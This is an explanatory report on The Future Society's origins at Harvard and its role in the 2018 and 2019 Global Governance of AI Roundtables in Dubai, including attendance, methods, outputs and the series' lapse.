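# The Future Society and the Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai

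## The Future Society's start at Harvard and its path to Dubai

The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI policy, meaning the laws, technical standards, codes of conduct and international bodies through which governments and others might steer artificial intelligence. It began on 3 October 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School (HKS), Harvard University's graduate school of public policy, and became a US nonprofit corporation in August 2016. In February 2018 and February 2019 it organized the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a meeting of AI experts, officials and executives in Dubai, hosted by the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most of the published record of these meetings comes from the people who ran them, so it matters who they were and what standing they had when the UAE approached them.

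Sources outside the organization confirm three founders. *Nicolas Miailhe*, a page on a past fellow of the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, names Miailhe as co-founder of "The Future Society at HKS". Lawfare's *Hugo Zylberberg* gives the same credit to Zylberberg, a Kennedy School graduate who later coordinated cybersecurity programs at Columbia University. InformIT's *Simon Mueller* also gives it to Mueller, a project leader at Boston Consulting Group. The three accounts are compatible, but they are only modest confirmation because people usually write such biographies themselves. Cyrus Hodes's claim to be a fourth founder is less settled.

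### What the Harvard tie amounted to

The Future Society's 2018 press release for the first roundtable, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI*, describes the organization as "based at" the Kennedy School. According to a later biography, the OECD speaker page *Nicolas Miailhe*, Miailhe "originally incubated" The Future Society at the school, and the organization is now independent.

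Evidence from Harvard suggests that The Future Society was a student group. Harvard Kennedy School lists it among its more than 80 student-run organizations. *Will You Still Have a Job When the Robots Arrive?* (2017), an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, calls the AI Initiative, which The Future Society began in 2015, a "Kennedy School student organization".

It was a well-connected student group. In November 2016 it organized a public forum on AI with the Belfer Center, the school's research center for security and science policy. The speakers included Edward Felten, then deputy chief technology officer at the White House science office, and David Kenny, the head of IBM's Watson business. The Harvard Crimson (2016) quoted Miailhe there as saying that his method was to "use the Government School as a vehicle to convene the University". *Artificial Intelligence & Biases*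 (2017), from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, lists the AI Initiative as a presenter of a panel on bias in algorithms three months later, along with three established Harvard bodies, including the Institute of Politics. This joint billing shows that Harvard's centers were willing to work with The Future Society, but not that it was a Harvard center itself.

Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, dates The Future Society's corporation to 2016 and lists it as "independent", with no parent body. The organization was very small at first. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, which compiles its tax filings, shows revenue of $20,100 in 2016 and $53,827 in 2017, all from contributions. In 2018, the year of the first roundtable, revenue was $167,015, including $70,615 in payment for services. This was the first such income in the filings, though the summary figures do not show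 who paid. The organization spent $231,749 that year, almost $65,000 more than it took in.

As far as these documents show, The Future Society was never a unit of the university. The name referred to a student organization at the school and, from August 2016, also to a separate charity whose president held a research fellowship there. "Incubated" describes this better than "based at". By February 2018 the charity had been legally separate for eighteen months, but a reader of the press release could easily have inferred institutional backing from Harvard, for which there is no evidence.

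### Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes

Before coming to Harvard, Miailhe was regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, a French aerospace and defense company. He had also started two nonprofit networks: Sisyphos in 2009, which linked people in India and Europe who were interested in emerging technologies, and People for Global Transformation in 2012, which advised cities on development. He earned a master's degree in public administration at the Kennedy School and stayed on as a fellow. The Tufts Institute for Global Leadership's *Nicolas Miailhe, Senior Visiting Research Fellow at Harvard Kennedy School* lists an earlier fellowship at the school's Ash Center and another with an institute affiliated with the MIT Media Lab. He held these posts as an individual, so they are not evidence of his organization's status, although the biographies conflate the two.

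He led The Future Society for its first nine years. His staff biography there, *Nicolas Miailhe*, says he was chief executive until December 2023. He then ran PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models, and remained chair of The Future Society's board.

Miailhe's interest in Dubai predates the roundtable. In the second half of 2017 he coordinated *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in the City* (2017), a special issue of a French journal published by the Veolia Institute. He contributed several interviews to it, including one about Dubai's "Artificial Intelligence Roadmap" and another about the use of "collective intelligence" in city government, an idea on which The Future Society would base its consultations. How the UAE's invitation came about is undocumented, but Miailhe was talking to people involved in Dubai's AI plans at about the time the UAE created its ministry. At some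 later point the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a public-policy school in Dubai, also listed him as a program director.

Hodes was the other public representative of the AI Initiative, and his position is harder to establish because he moved from the organizer's side to the host's. He too held a Kennedy School master's degree, and he co-founded the AI Initiative in 2015. The biographical notes to an article by Miailhe and Hodes (2018), in *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, list him as vice-president and director for AI at The Future Society. They also list a robotics start-up and a biotech venture that he was running, but no UAE post. In the press release of February 2018 he still spoke as director of the AI Initiative, praising the minister's "visionary leadership".

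Within months he was working for that minister. *Cyrus Hodes* (2018), a biography from that September, calls him adviser to the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, in the Prime Minister's Office, where he oversaw work on the international governance of AI. It refers to the AI Initiative in the past tense. That year, Miailhe, his colleague Arohi Jain and a partner from DATAIA proposed a panel on the global governance of AI to the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. Their proposal lists Hodes under "Government, Asia-Pacific Group" and planned speakers from "China, UAE and Western Europe", so The Future Society itself regarded him as a UAE official by then. It describes the first roundtable as a past event.

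The advisory post therefore most likely began between mid-February and September 2018, but its end date is less certain. The Foresight Institute's *Cyrus Hodes*, an undated biography, says he "most recently served" as adviser and also calls him a senior adviser to The Future Society. The Future Society's tax filing for 2020 shows that it paid him $30,288 as a director. He may have left the government by then, or he may have held both roles at once.

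A later biography, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Cyrus Hodes*, says that Hodes "led" the roundtables, in the plural, while adviser at the Prime Minister's Office. That could be right for 2019, but for 2018 it conflicts with the press release, unless he already held the government post and the release left it out. The biography also calls him a co-founder of The Future Society, while the documents of 2017 and 2018 credit him only with co-founding the AI Initiative. Whatever his exact titles, Hodes had directed The Future Society's AI program before he went to work for the minister who had commissioned its first roundtable, so later praise between the two offices is weak evidence about either.

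### The Global Civic Debate

Before Dubai, the AI Initiative had mostly put on panels. Its first attempt at consulting large numbers of people was the Global Civic Debate, a seven-month online discussion that was open to anyone and under way by October 2017. That month Jain, its project manager, presented it at a Spanish academic center at Harvard and asked the audience to contribute (RCC Harvard, *Civic Debate on the Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The discussion took place in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian on Assembl, a web platform built for such discussions. The organizers also held 21 events, some online and some in person, and sent participants 21 newsletters.

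The Future Society published the results in September 2018 as *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. Its executive summary reports about 2,200 participants and "more than 3,300 contributions". The detailed figures show 1,291 proposals, written by 702 people, and 2,074 votes. Together these make 3,365, so the headline number almost certainly counts votes as contributions. The proposal to the Internet Governance Forum describes them as "more than 3,300 proposals for actionable policy recommendations", which looks like an overstatement by a factor of about two and a half. Fewer than a third of the participants wrote anything, and those who did averaged under two proposals each. That is a respectable turnout for a volunteer exercise on an abstract subject, but it was a discussion among several hundred interested people and not a sample of world opinion.

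Seventeen partners took part:

- **Research and futures groups:** the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Nesta, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the Millennium Project and the World Future Society.
- **French bodies:** the data protection authority CNIL, the national digital council CNNum, the newspaper Les Echos, the magazine Usbek & Rica, the business cluster Cap Digital and the consultancy Bluenove.
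- **Others:** the engineers' association IEEE, the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Tencent Research Institute in China and H5, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers.

The executive summary does not explain what each organization did. The French share is large for a debate described as global. No Russian organization appears, although Russian was one of the debate's five languages.

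The organizers called the procedure a "collective intelligence exercise", their term for pooling many people's views by a structured method and summarizing them in a report. Participants wrote contributions and voted on the platform. The Future Society's team then "synthesized" the material, "curated" seven insights from it and set out four groups of recommendations. The executive summary contains no rule linking votes to conclusions and no count of support for any single proposal, so an outsider cannot tell from it which ideas were popular among the 2,200 and which the editors favored. It also credits the recommendations inconsistently, stating in one place that "we" developed them and in another that "the debate community put forward" the same list.

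The editors may have influenced the recommendations. The first group calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and an "AI4SDGs Center" to apply AI to the UN's development goals. A few pages later, The Future Society includes both in its own plans, supporting the panel and describing the center as "our proposal". Participants may well have suggested them independently. The other recommendations include technical standards, a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, a global data exchange and financial modelling of new social safety nets. The insights are mostly broad enough that few people would object to them, such as that trust in AI is "a universal desire" and that governance should be agile. The most specific insight, that blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant digital ledger) might secure personal data and help to govern AI, comes with an admission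 that such uses are largely unexplored.

Marietje Schaake, then a member of the European Parliament, gave a keynote speech alongside Miailhe at the report's public launch, according to the European Commission's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The only outside discussion of the report of any length, by Hannah Bergstrom in the Diplomatic Courier in October 2018, summarized the seven insights approvingly but did not examine how the organizers had reached them.

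The Future Society presented the first roundtable as "building on" this debate, but the roundtable met in February 2018, seven months before the debate's report came out. The organizers could therefore bring to Dubai only their experience in running a consultation, some interim material and a list of contacts. Nicolas Economou, the chief executive of H5, one of the seventeen partners, chaired the roundtable's committee on AI in the law.

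### The host

The World Government Summit, now called the World Governments Summit, is the UAE's annual gathering of governments and experts in Dubai. It gave the roundtable a venue and an audience of officials. Omar Sultan Al Olama managed both the summit and the new AI ministry. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, made him Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in a cabinet reshuffle in October 2017, when he was 27. He was already the summit's managing director, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, published at the time. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* says he had also been deputy director of the cabinet ministry's department for future planning, where he worked on a national strategy extending to 2071. The UAE Embassy (2024) calls the ministerial post the first of its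 kind in the world. In 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to his responsibilities.

At first, the ministry's purpose was domestic. Sheikh Mohammed wanted the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI, and Al Olama's task was to bring the technology into government services and the wider economy. In an early interview for *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech*, Cynthia Johnson found him confident about what AI would do for his country.

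A forum on global governance went well beyond Al Olama's brief as minister. The clearest statement of what he wanted from it is in The Future Society's press release, which says the UAE and the AI Initiative sought policy recommendations and "a roadmap for ultimate adoption by nations around the world". That was ambitious for a one-day meeting, and the wording may be more the organizers' than Al Olama's. But it suited a small, rich state that had just created the first ministry of this kind and already ran a summit that other governments attended. The roundtable met on 10 February 2018, less than four months after he took office.

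## The first roundtable, February 2018

The one-day roundtable met on a Saturday, the day before the sixth World Government Summit opened in Dubai. Al Olama convened it as AI minister. Three days earlier, TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), drawing on the UAE's official news agency, had announced it as the "Global AI Governance Forum". The notice quoted the minister at length but did not mention The Future Society.

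### Who organized it

In its press release that month, The Future Society wrote that its AI Initiative "was invited to contribute to the organization and deliberations" of a forum held under the minister's auspices. But in its later proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, it wrote that it had "led the organisation" of a roundtable "commissioned by the UAE Minister of State for AI". The technology news site Futurism, whose reporter attended, named the AI Initiative and the minister as joint organizers.

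The evidence suggests that the minister and The Future Society organized the roundtable jointly, with the minister as host and client and The Future Society doing much of the practical work. Even the press release, further down, gives the aims that "the UAE and The AI Initiative" had "in organizing the roundtable". Its modest opening was probably a courtesy to the host. In the forum proposal, however, The Future Society had reason to stress its record because it was applying for a place on a UN program.

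The Future Society's claim to have led the roundtable is credible for the agenda and the method, since the AI Initiative had been running the Global Civic Debate and Al Olama's ministry was new. But the evidence for the claim comes from The Future Society itself. The World Government Summit's page for the following year's session, *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*, names no organizer for either meeting. Futurism is only partly independent on this point, because its reporter had "exclusive access" and repeated the organizers' stated aim almost word for word.

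The Future Society's press release named four people besides the minister. Miailhe spoke about the method and the range of participants. Hodes spoke for the AI Initiative, though he may already have been advising the minister. Nicolas Economou of the legal technology company H5 chaired the committee on AI in the law. Alex Kotran was the press contact, with a Future Society email address.

Kotran also had a tie to H5. According to the Milken Institute's *Alex Kotran*, a biography he supplied, H5 hired him in 2018 to launch its social impact arm, where he organized "dozens of AI Governance summits". The biography does not mention The Future Society, so H5 may have lent him to the roundtable or hired him after it. Either way, H5 had a commercial interest in one of the subjects discussed, and its chief executive chaired the committee on it. This is common at meetings between industry and government,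 but it matters when judging how independent the advice was.

### Who attended

Published counts of the participants range from more than 50 to over 100. Futurism counted "more than 50 of the world's leading experts in AI" in a report on the day. The Future Society's website gives the number as "more than 90 leading experts, scientists, and practitioners". The press release puts it at "almost 100" people, and the proposal to the Internet Governance Forum at "over 100", including investors and regulators.

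A total attendance in the nineties fits nearly all of this evidence. Futurism's lower figure may count only the AI specialists and leave out the officials and executives who were also there. The outlier is "over 100", which The Future Society wrote months later in an application. None of the four counts comes with a list of names.

The participants came from more than 20 countries. Futurism named several prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Anima Anandkumar, then at Amazon. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the risks of AI, also attended. Other participants came from Microsoft, Facebook, OpenAI, the OECD, the UN and IEEE. Futurism listed the governments of Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE. The list was incomplete, but it did not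 include the United States or China, both of which a roadmap for all nations would have needed.

### The discussion

The meeting took place behind closed doors. Futurism later added a note to its article that remarks from the event were not for attribution, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for what. The minister opened the day by predicting that it would "change history". He compared the moment to the one that produced the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, and said the stakes were now higher.

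Participants discussed AI in transport, health, energy, finance and law. Law had its own committee, but it is unclear whether the other sectors did. TradeArabia's list of the nine sectors in the UAE's national AI strategy includes transport, health and renewable energy, but not finance or law. The UAE's domestic priorities therefore probably shaped part of the agenda, and Economou's involvement may explain why law was included.

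Miailhe said in the press release that the deliberations used "pioneering collective intelligence methodologies and cognitive tools". He did not describe them, and Futurism's two articles mention only panels and general discussion. There is no public account of how the organizers collected views, weighed them or settled disagreements, so there is little evidence that the roundtable's method differed much from that of an ordinary expert meeting.

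Much of the debate that Futurism reported that day was about how fast governments should adopt AI. Several panelists thought they were moving too slowly, and one recommended appointing a minister for AI, "like Dubai does". Others asked whether every technology, including DNA, would then need its own minister. Some favored paying for innovation, while others feared that this would leave governments with even less control. A proposal for fully open access to AI met the objection that malicious users would benefit too. The group moved toward a compromise in which governments would fund only certain tasks and open only certain things. The reporter suggested that the AI minister should choose which ones, a post the host already had.

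The next day, Futurism reported a broader agreement. The participants thought that banning or over-regulating research would drive it underground. They thought governments should instead reward the research with the most benefit and least risk, and invest heavily in AI themselves so they could anticipate problems. Any government could follow this advice alone, so it had little to do with global governance. The reporter concluded that the day had ended with "few clear answers" and that participants hoped for concrete steps in the forthcoming report.

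### Whether the UAE paid

There is no known record of the UAE paying The Future Society. The Future Society did not mention money in the press release or the forum proposal, though the word "commissioned" suggests a client and perhaps a fee.

The tax filings offer only circumstantial evidence that the UAE paid The Future Society. The organization's income from services began in 2018 at $70,615, rose to $313,199 in 2019 and fell to $56,260 in 2020, according to ProPublica's figures. Services brought in two-thirds of its revenue in 2019, the year of the second, larger roundtable. Fees from the UAE could explain this pattern, but so could fees from other clients, and the figures don't show who paid.

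The 2018 figures also do not add up. The Future Society ended 2017 with net assets of $29,345. A deficit of $64,734 in 2018 should have left it about $35,000 in debt, yet it ended the year with $30,427. Either the recorded spending is wrong or some other adjustment of about $65,800 is missing from the summary. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society* lists no revenue for 2018, but it also shows zeros for 2016 and 2017 alongside the same year-end assets as ProPublica, so the zeros are almost certainly blank fields. A fee from the UAE is plausible, but these accounts don't show whether there was one or how large it was.

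### The summary report

The organizers set out the results in the "Summary Report - Dubai Global Governance of AI Roundtable". Its main points are preserved in the organizers' participant pack, which Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached to his trip report after attending the second roundtable. In the pack, the organizers describe the 2018 meeting as a "collective intelligence exercise" for gathering information, listing existing and proposed policies and hearing new perspectives.

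The central idea is a system of governance in four layers, from values that everyone might share down to the controls in a particular machine. The table gives each layer's content as it appears in the pack. The right-hand column adds an example that is not in the 2018 report, showing how each layer might apply to privacy when a hospital wants to train an AI system on patients' scans.

| Layer | Content in the pack | Illustration: privacy in a hospital |
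|---|---|---|
| Central values | People are equal in fundamental rights, dignity and freedom to flourish | Respect for patients' dignity includes respect for their private lives |
| General principles | Ethics | The hospital should use records only in ways that patients could reasonably expect |
| Public policy instruments | Norms and legislation | A law sets the conditions for training AI on medical records and lets patients complain to a regulator |
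| Implementation-level instruments | Standards, codes of practice and technical controls | The hospital removes names from the scans, encrypts the files and logs who opens them |

The layers help to locate a failure. If the law is sound but the hospital leaves its files unencrypted, the problem is in the bottom layer. The layers are less useful when two aims conflict. A more accurate system may need more scans than patients want to share, and the four layers include no rule for deciding how many to collect. The organizers also left open which common values the world should uphold and who can legitimately make rules based on them. Countries that disagree about privacy would probably disagree about both questions.

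The scheme may owe something to Economou. Within three months of the roundtable, he gave a talk at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to the Diplomatic Courier, he asked which central values AI should advance, and which principles, policies, technical standards and codes of practice a framework should contain. These are nearly the same layers as in the scheme, in the same order, though he may instead have taken them from the roundtable.

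The summary's second main point is that some human agency is essential in every case, but the right amount depends on the type of AI system and changes over time. A film recommendation, for example, needs less supervision than a medical diagnosis. The organizers give no test for deciding how much human intervention a given system needs, so a regulator would have to write one.

They also wanted measures of how well an AI system works that people without technical training could understand. They wanted measures of AI's effect on society to include citizens' well-being as well as gross domestic product. The pack does not propose a particular index.

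The most practical part is a short list of tools for governments:

- **Regulatory sandboxes** let companies try out new technology under a regulator's supervision, usually on a small scale and with some rules relaxed.
- **Data exchanges** would give people control over the use of their data while making larger and more varied collections available for AI. The Global Civic Debate's report also recommended one.
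- **Government-sponsored evaluations** would test AI systems by scientifically sound methods, so that buyers and regulators need not rely on a developer's own claims.
- **AI in public services** would make government information easier for citizens to find.

The pack also mentions digital identity. A ministry could try any of these policies, but the pack doesn't cover their cost, their legal basis or which agency should run them. The two purposes of the data exchanges are also in tension, because people who gain control of their data may choose to withhold it.

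Finally, the organizers recommended five subjects for further study. Education covered training for policymakers and citizens, new skills for workers and changes to school systems. Trust concerned public acceptance of AI in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Privacy concerned the balance between protecting personal data and using it for vital services. Competence concerned how to ensure that the people who operate AI systems have the right abilities, and bias concerned how to measure, prevent and correct bias in algorithms.

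### How close it came to a roadmap

The organizers' stated aim was a roadmap for nations to adopt. Such a roadmap would set out what governments should do, in what order and through which institutions. The points in the pack name no country, institution or deadline, and they leave several basic questions for later. The full report may have been more detailed than this condensed version, but the organizers' plans suggest that the main work remained. For 2019 they wanted "more implementable and practical solutions", and the World Government Summit's page for that year still described the layered framework as something the roundtable "is developing".

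The Future Society made a larger claim in its proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, where it said the roundtable had resulted in "a highly visible and actionable report and action plan", delivered to the minister, "to create a revolving global platform for AI governance". No action plan appears in the participant pack, though a page headed "Roadmap to 2019" gives a timetable of calls and papers for the next meeting. The proposal's wording suggests that any such plan was at least partly about making the roundtable a regular event, which the organizers did try to do.

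Economou gave a more measured assessment in a talk that spring. According to the Diplomatic Courier, he said that international cooperation on governing AI was still insufficient, and that the Dubai roundtable was one of several "emerging endeavors" that deserved praise. His assessment was about right. The one-day meeting produced a sensible agenda and a reason to meet again, but nothing a government could adopt as it stood.

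## The second roundtable, February 2019, and the end of the series

The second roundtable drew about 250 people, more than twice as many as the first, and took six months to prepare. The fullest account of it is in a 2020 report that The Future Society wrote for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada, France and other governments had launched that June. The account needs careful reading because The Future Society was assessing its own work when it picked the roundtable as one of 30 promising initiatives from a catalogue of 214. Yet the entry lists the World Government Summit as the organization responsible and includes The Future Society only among the institutes involved.

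### Preparation

Work on the second roundtable began in August 2018. According to the participant pack in Juárez Mojica's trip report, the organizers planned a welcome call in October, two rounds of expert calls between November and January, and the meeting in February. Meanwhile, their team drafted background papers on the main topics, so that people from different fields would start from the same facts.

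The papers and the calls depended on each other. In the first round of calls, the experts would add their knowledge to the drafts and identify the most pressing questions. The second round was for planning the work in Dubai. This was a recognizable method, and the organizers had not described one in 2018.

The fourteen topics fell into four clusters:

| Cluster | Topics |
|---|---|
| Mapping the rise of AI and its governance | Current technology and its likely path; geopolitics; agile governance; interpretable and explainable AI |
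| Governing AI in different contexts | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can; "smart" governance; adoption in developing countries; courts and legal practice |
| AI for the UN's development goals, and international cooperation | Shared data and an "AI commons"; a proposed international panel on AI; AI for the development goals |
| Making the AI revolution work for everyone | Safety and cybersecurity; economic and social effects; trust in AI and the stories people tell about it |

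The organizers asked each participant to choose one topic from each of the four clusters, so a judge could not spend the whole day on AI in the courts, and a computer scientist had to choose a topic from the cluster on society at large.

According to the GPAI report, a team of three women and one man co-produced the event. They came from France, India, Belgium and "UK/Singapore", and had worked in think tanks, civil society, business and government. About 20 volunteers from several continents helped them, along with two directors, one from the Middle East and one from Europe. Fourteen papers in six months is a lot for four people, so the volunteers may well have helped draft them.

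The entry gives no names. The directors were most likely Miailhe and Hodes. The four co-producers are harder to identify. Arohi Jain may have been one of them, since she was still working with Miailhe on the 2018 proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The Future Society again described its role in two ways, writing in a press release on its website that it was "honored to facilitate" the second roundtable and in a separate notice there that it was "organizing the second edition". This time an outside source supports the second description. Emerj, an AI research firm whose chief executive, Daniel Faggella, took part, credited IEEE and The Future Society with "an excellent job organizing the roundtable".

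### Three days in Dubai

The organizers gave partner bodies two days to hold their own meetings before the roundtable. An expert group from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, met on both days. On the afternoon of 8 February, IEEE and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, discussed how to promote teaching ethics to engineers. The next afternoon, IEEE met with the Council on Extended Intelligence, which it had helped set up.

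On the evening of 8 February there was also a meeting about a "Global Data Commons", a shared pool of large data sets for training AI. According to the World Government Summit's *Global Data Commons International Task Force Roundtable*, more than 40 institutions had submitted position papers on it. An AI center for the UN's development goals, which was "being set up in Dubai", would also use the data. The Future Society had proposed this center in its civic debate report, so at least one of its ideas had reached the summit's program, whether or not the center ever opened.

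The roundtable itself ran from 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on Sunday 10 February. The World Government Summit put attendance at 250, as did *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* by Marek Havrda (2019), who chaired one of the subcommittees and was policy director at GoodAI, a Czech company that researches general AI. The figure may be the number of people the organizers expected. The GPAI report says the two roundtables together brought in "over 200 experts in total", which would be an odd way to describe 250 people in 2019 on top of more than 90 in 2018.

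The event consisted of small discussions, with no panels or keynote speeches. Faggella recalled dozens of tables spread over three or four sessions of about an hour each. If all 250 people attended four topics, each topic drew about 70 people on average, too many for one conversation. This is presumably why the organizers split the fourteen groups into subcommittees.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, came back for the second meeting. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and people from OpenAI, Oxford and Stanford also attended. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, chaired a session on governing AGI. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, chaired a group on stories about AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*. Her group's questions included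 whether negative stories about AI were a concern and which cultures' stories policymakers seldom heard.

### What the tables discussed

Havrda's subcommittee dealt with gradual economic and social change. Its main idea was that governments could ease the effects of automation through rules outside labor law. One such rule would require certain personal services to keep a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or supervises automated work. The formal reason would be consumer safety, but the rule would also protect jobs. A care home that used AI to monitor its residents, for example, would still have to keep staff on duty.

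Another idea was a "tax on attention", which companies would pay according to how much time people spent on their products or services. People are awake for only about 16 hours a day, so their attention is limited. A company that paid tax on every hour people used its app would have a reason to make each hour more valuable instead of making people stay longer. Havrda thought this would work if the tax were "well-constructed", but such a tax would be hard to design, because a simple tax on time would fall as heavily on an online language course as on a feed of short videos.

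The subcommittee also considered a tax break for companies that buy machines. A company with a clear plan for its staff could deduct the whole cost of a machine from its taxable income at once, instead of over several years as is normal. The group included people from IEEE, the accounting firm PwC and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Havrda wrote that any new rules should not make businesses less competitive.

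His takeaways from the roundtable as a whole were more ambitious. He wanted a "CERN for AI", a joint effort to build AGI, named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. He argued that it would let the best researchers cooperate with the highest possible security, though private companies would need incentives to join. Meanwhile, governments, companies, nonprofits and the public would work toward agreements on sharing the benefits. He also thought that experts understood the immediate risks of AI, such as loss of privacy, and the risks to human survival better than the risks in between.

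The topics at Juárez Mojica's tables were closer to a regulator's daily work. Participants at the first table compared two ways to make technical standards for AI. A public authority can write the standards itself, or wait for researchers and companies to develop them and then adopt the result. The participants discussed both as light regulation that would leave room for new technology.

At Juárez Mojica's second table, on government capability, participants described smart-city projects in Singapore and an education application in Finland. He suggested also using smart cameras for public security, which he thought could strengthen the rule of law in countries such as Mexico. He reports no objections on privacy grounds, although privacy had been one of the five subjects for further study in 2018.

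Participants at the third table asked whether education was a duty of the state alone. They thought schools should decide what education was for before choosing the technology. They also worried that some countries could not afford the technology, and discussed whether richer countries might pay for it.

The last table was about civilian drones, which would need traffic controllers, landing sites, communications equipment and perhaps a new authority. Juárez Mojica proposed a funding model from telecommunications, the field he knew, where companies pay the state for the right to use a band of radio frequencies. Drone operators could pay for a flight license, and the fees would fund the infrastructure. This was one of the day's more practical suggestions, though it had little to do with AI. Of his four tables, only the one on government capability had a title that matched the list of fourteen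 topics, so the organizers must have changed or subdivided the program before the meeting.

At the AGI session, Faggella presented his firm's survey of AI researchers, and at another table he described efforts in India to translate textbooks by machine. He wrote that AGI was still a minor subject in AI policy, but that policymakers knew more about AI than they had a year or two before. He was glad to see the organizations getting along, but suspected they would fight once their recommendations began to influence regulation.

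None of the three men reported a vote, an agreed text or a joint decision at the roundtable. Juárez Mojica did report that the OECD expert group had approved a draft text in outline that same weekend.

### The three objectives

The organizers had set out to gather information about AI and its governance around the world, turn it into a framework and guidelines that the UAE and other governments could use, and serve as "the world's authoritative forum" on the subject.

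They largely met the first goal. According to the GPAI report, the 2019 meeting led to fourteen background papers on subjects from cybersecurity and geopolitics to international development. One of them may have reached a wider audience through *How do we govern the complex intersection between AI and cybersecurity?*, an article for an OECD website by Lannquist, Loke and colleagues, including Hodes. It summarized The Future Society's work on one of the fourteen topics. The article sorted cyberattacks by whether the attacker steals information, alters it or blocks access to it, and suggested that AI developers borrow security practices such as paying outsiders to find flaws. It does not mention the roundtable, so the connection is likely but not confirmed.

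The evidence on the second objective is much weaker. The GPAI report refers to a "comprehensive report" from the roundtable with a summary for policymakers. It cites the number of conferences, experts, topics and papers as signs of effectiveness, but names no government that had used any of the papers. The nearest thing to official use comes from Juárez Mojica, who told his institute that what he had learned at the roundtable, the OECD meeting and the summit could help Mexico write a national AI strategy. No government is known to have based a law or policy on the papers.

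The third objective depended on continuity. The organizers wrote in the participant pack that an authoritative forum "requires an annual convening", but they held only two. By 2020 The Future Society was using a less demanding test. In the GPAI report, it measured success by "synergies", new partnerships and a more inclusive conversation. The roundtable probably did well on the first two, since it brought several international bodies to the same hotel for three days. But these results are hard to measure, and a government looking for guidelines could not have used them.

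### Why the series stopped

The GPAI report lists three lasting hurdles. Developers had little interest in contributing to a policy debate. People from different backgrounds struggled to agree on definitions, even though the organizers had written the background papers partly to solve that problem. The roundtable was also expensive to keep going. The report gives no budget, but flying in experts from several continents every year would have been far beyond The Future Society's own means, so the series needed a host willing to keep paying.

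According to the report, the organizers postponed the 2020 edition because of Covid-19 travel restrictions. But both earlier roundtables met in February, and most countries did not close their borders until March 2020, so either the organizers had already planned a later date or something else had delayed them first. At the end of 2020 The Future Society still described the roundtable as an annual event, but there is no sign that a third ever took place.

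At the 2024 summit, the UAE held another AI roundtable, "Towards a Future of Responsible AI", without The Future Society. It was much smaller, with 33 delegates, mostly executives and officials. The World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the speakers. The UAE Government's white paper on the proceedings, *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), reports that the delegates called for a global ethical code, open-source AI and the use of existing laws where possible.

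The Future Society almost certainly had no formal part in it. The white paper's delegate list does not include the organization, and its credits name only five people, all apparently from the UAE's AI office. Stronger evidence is that the UAE Government, in describing earlier work on AI governance, cited European laws and guidelines and its own appointment of an AI minister in 2017, but left out the roundtables of 2018 and 2019. Al Olama had convened the first roundtable and wrote the white paper's foreword, so his government was the one most likely to build on the roundtables' results.

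### The Athens Roundtable and the work since

By the time the Dubai series lapsed, The Future Society had started another, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. It began in 2019 and took up a subject that had been one of Dubai's fourteen topics. In an older profile on Idealist, a jobs site for nonprofits, the organization gave the Dubai roundtable as its example of a "leading international forum". In a newer profile, it calls the Athens Roundtable its "annual flagship event" and does not mention Dubai.

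The Athens Roundtable does not depend on a single government. The Jain Family Institute's *JFI co-hosts international roundtable on AI governance with UNESCO, Future Society* describes an early edition on 16 and 17 November, most likely in 2020. The co-hosts included UNESCO, a European Parliament panel on science and technology, and the National Judicial College, an American school for judges. The president of Greece was its patron. The event has also met outside Athens. The fourth edition was at the European Parliament in Brussels in 2022, the fifth in Washington in 2023 and the seventh in London on 4 December 2025. Because several hosts share the work and the event can move to another city, it could survive the loss of a sponsor, which may have ended the Dubai series.

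The event's topics have changed with the technology. The Brussels meeting was about enforcing rules on AI. The Washington meeting dealt with generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and produced eight recommendations. In London, experts discussed how to prevent and respond to serious AI incidents. Niki Iliadis oversees the event as head of the organization's international work, according to her Future Society staff biography. She had also managed the GPAI report.

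The Future Society also still runs large consultations. For France's AI Action Summit in 2025, it gathered the views of 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts, several times as many people as had joined its Global Civic Debate. This was an official consultation for a summit France had already decided to hold, so the organization no longer had to set up the forum as well as provide advice.

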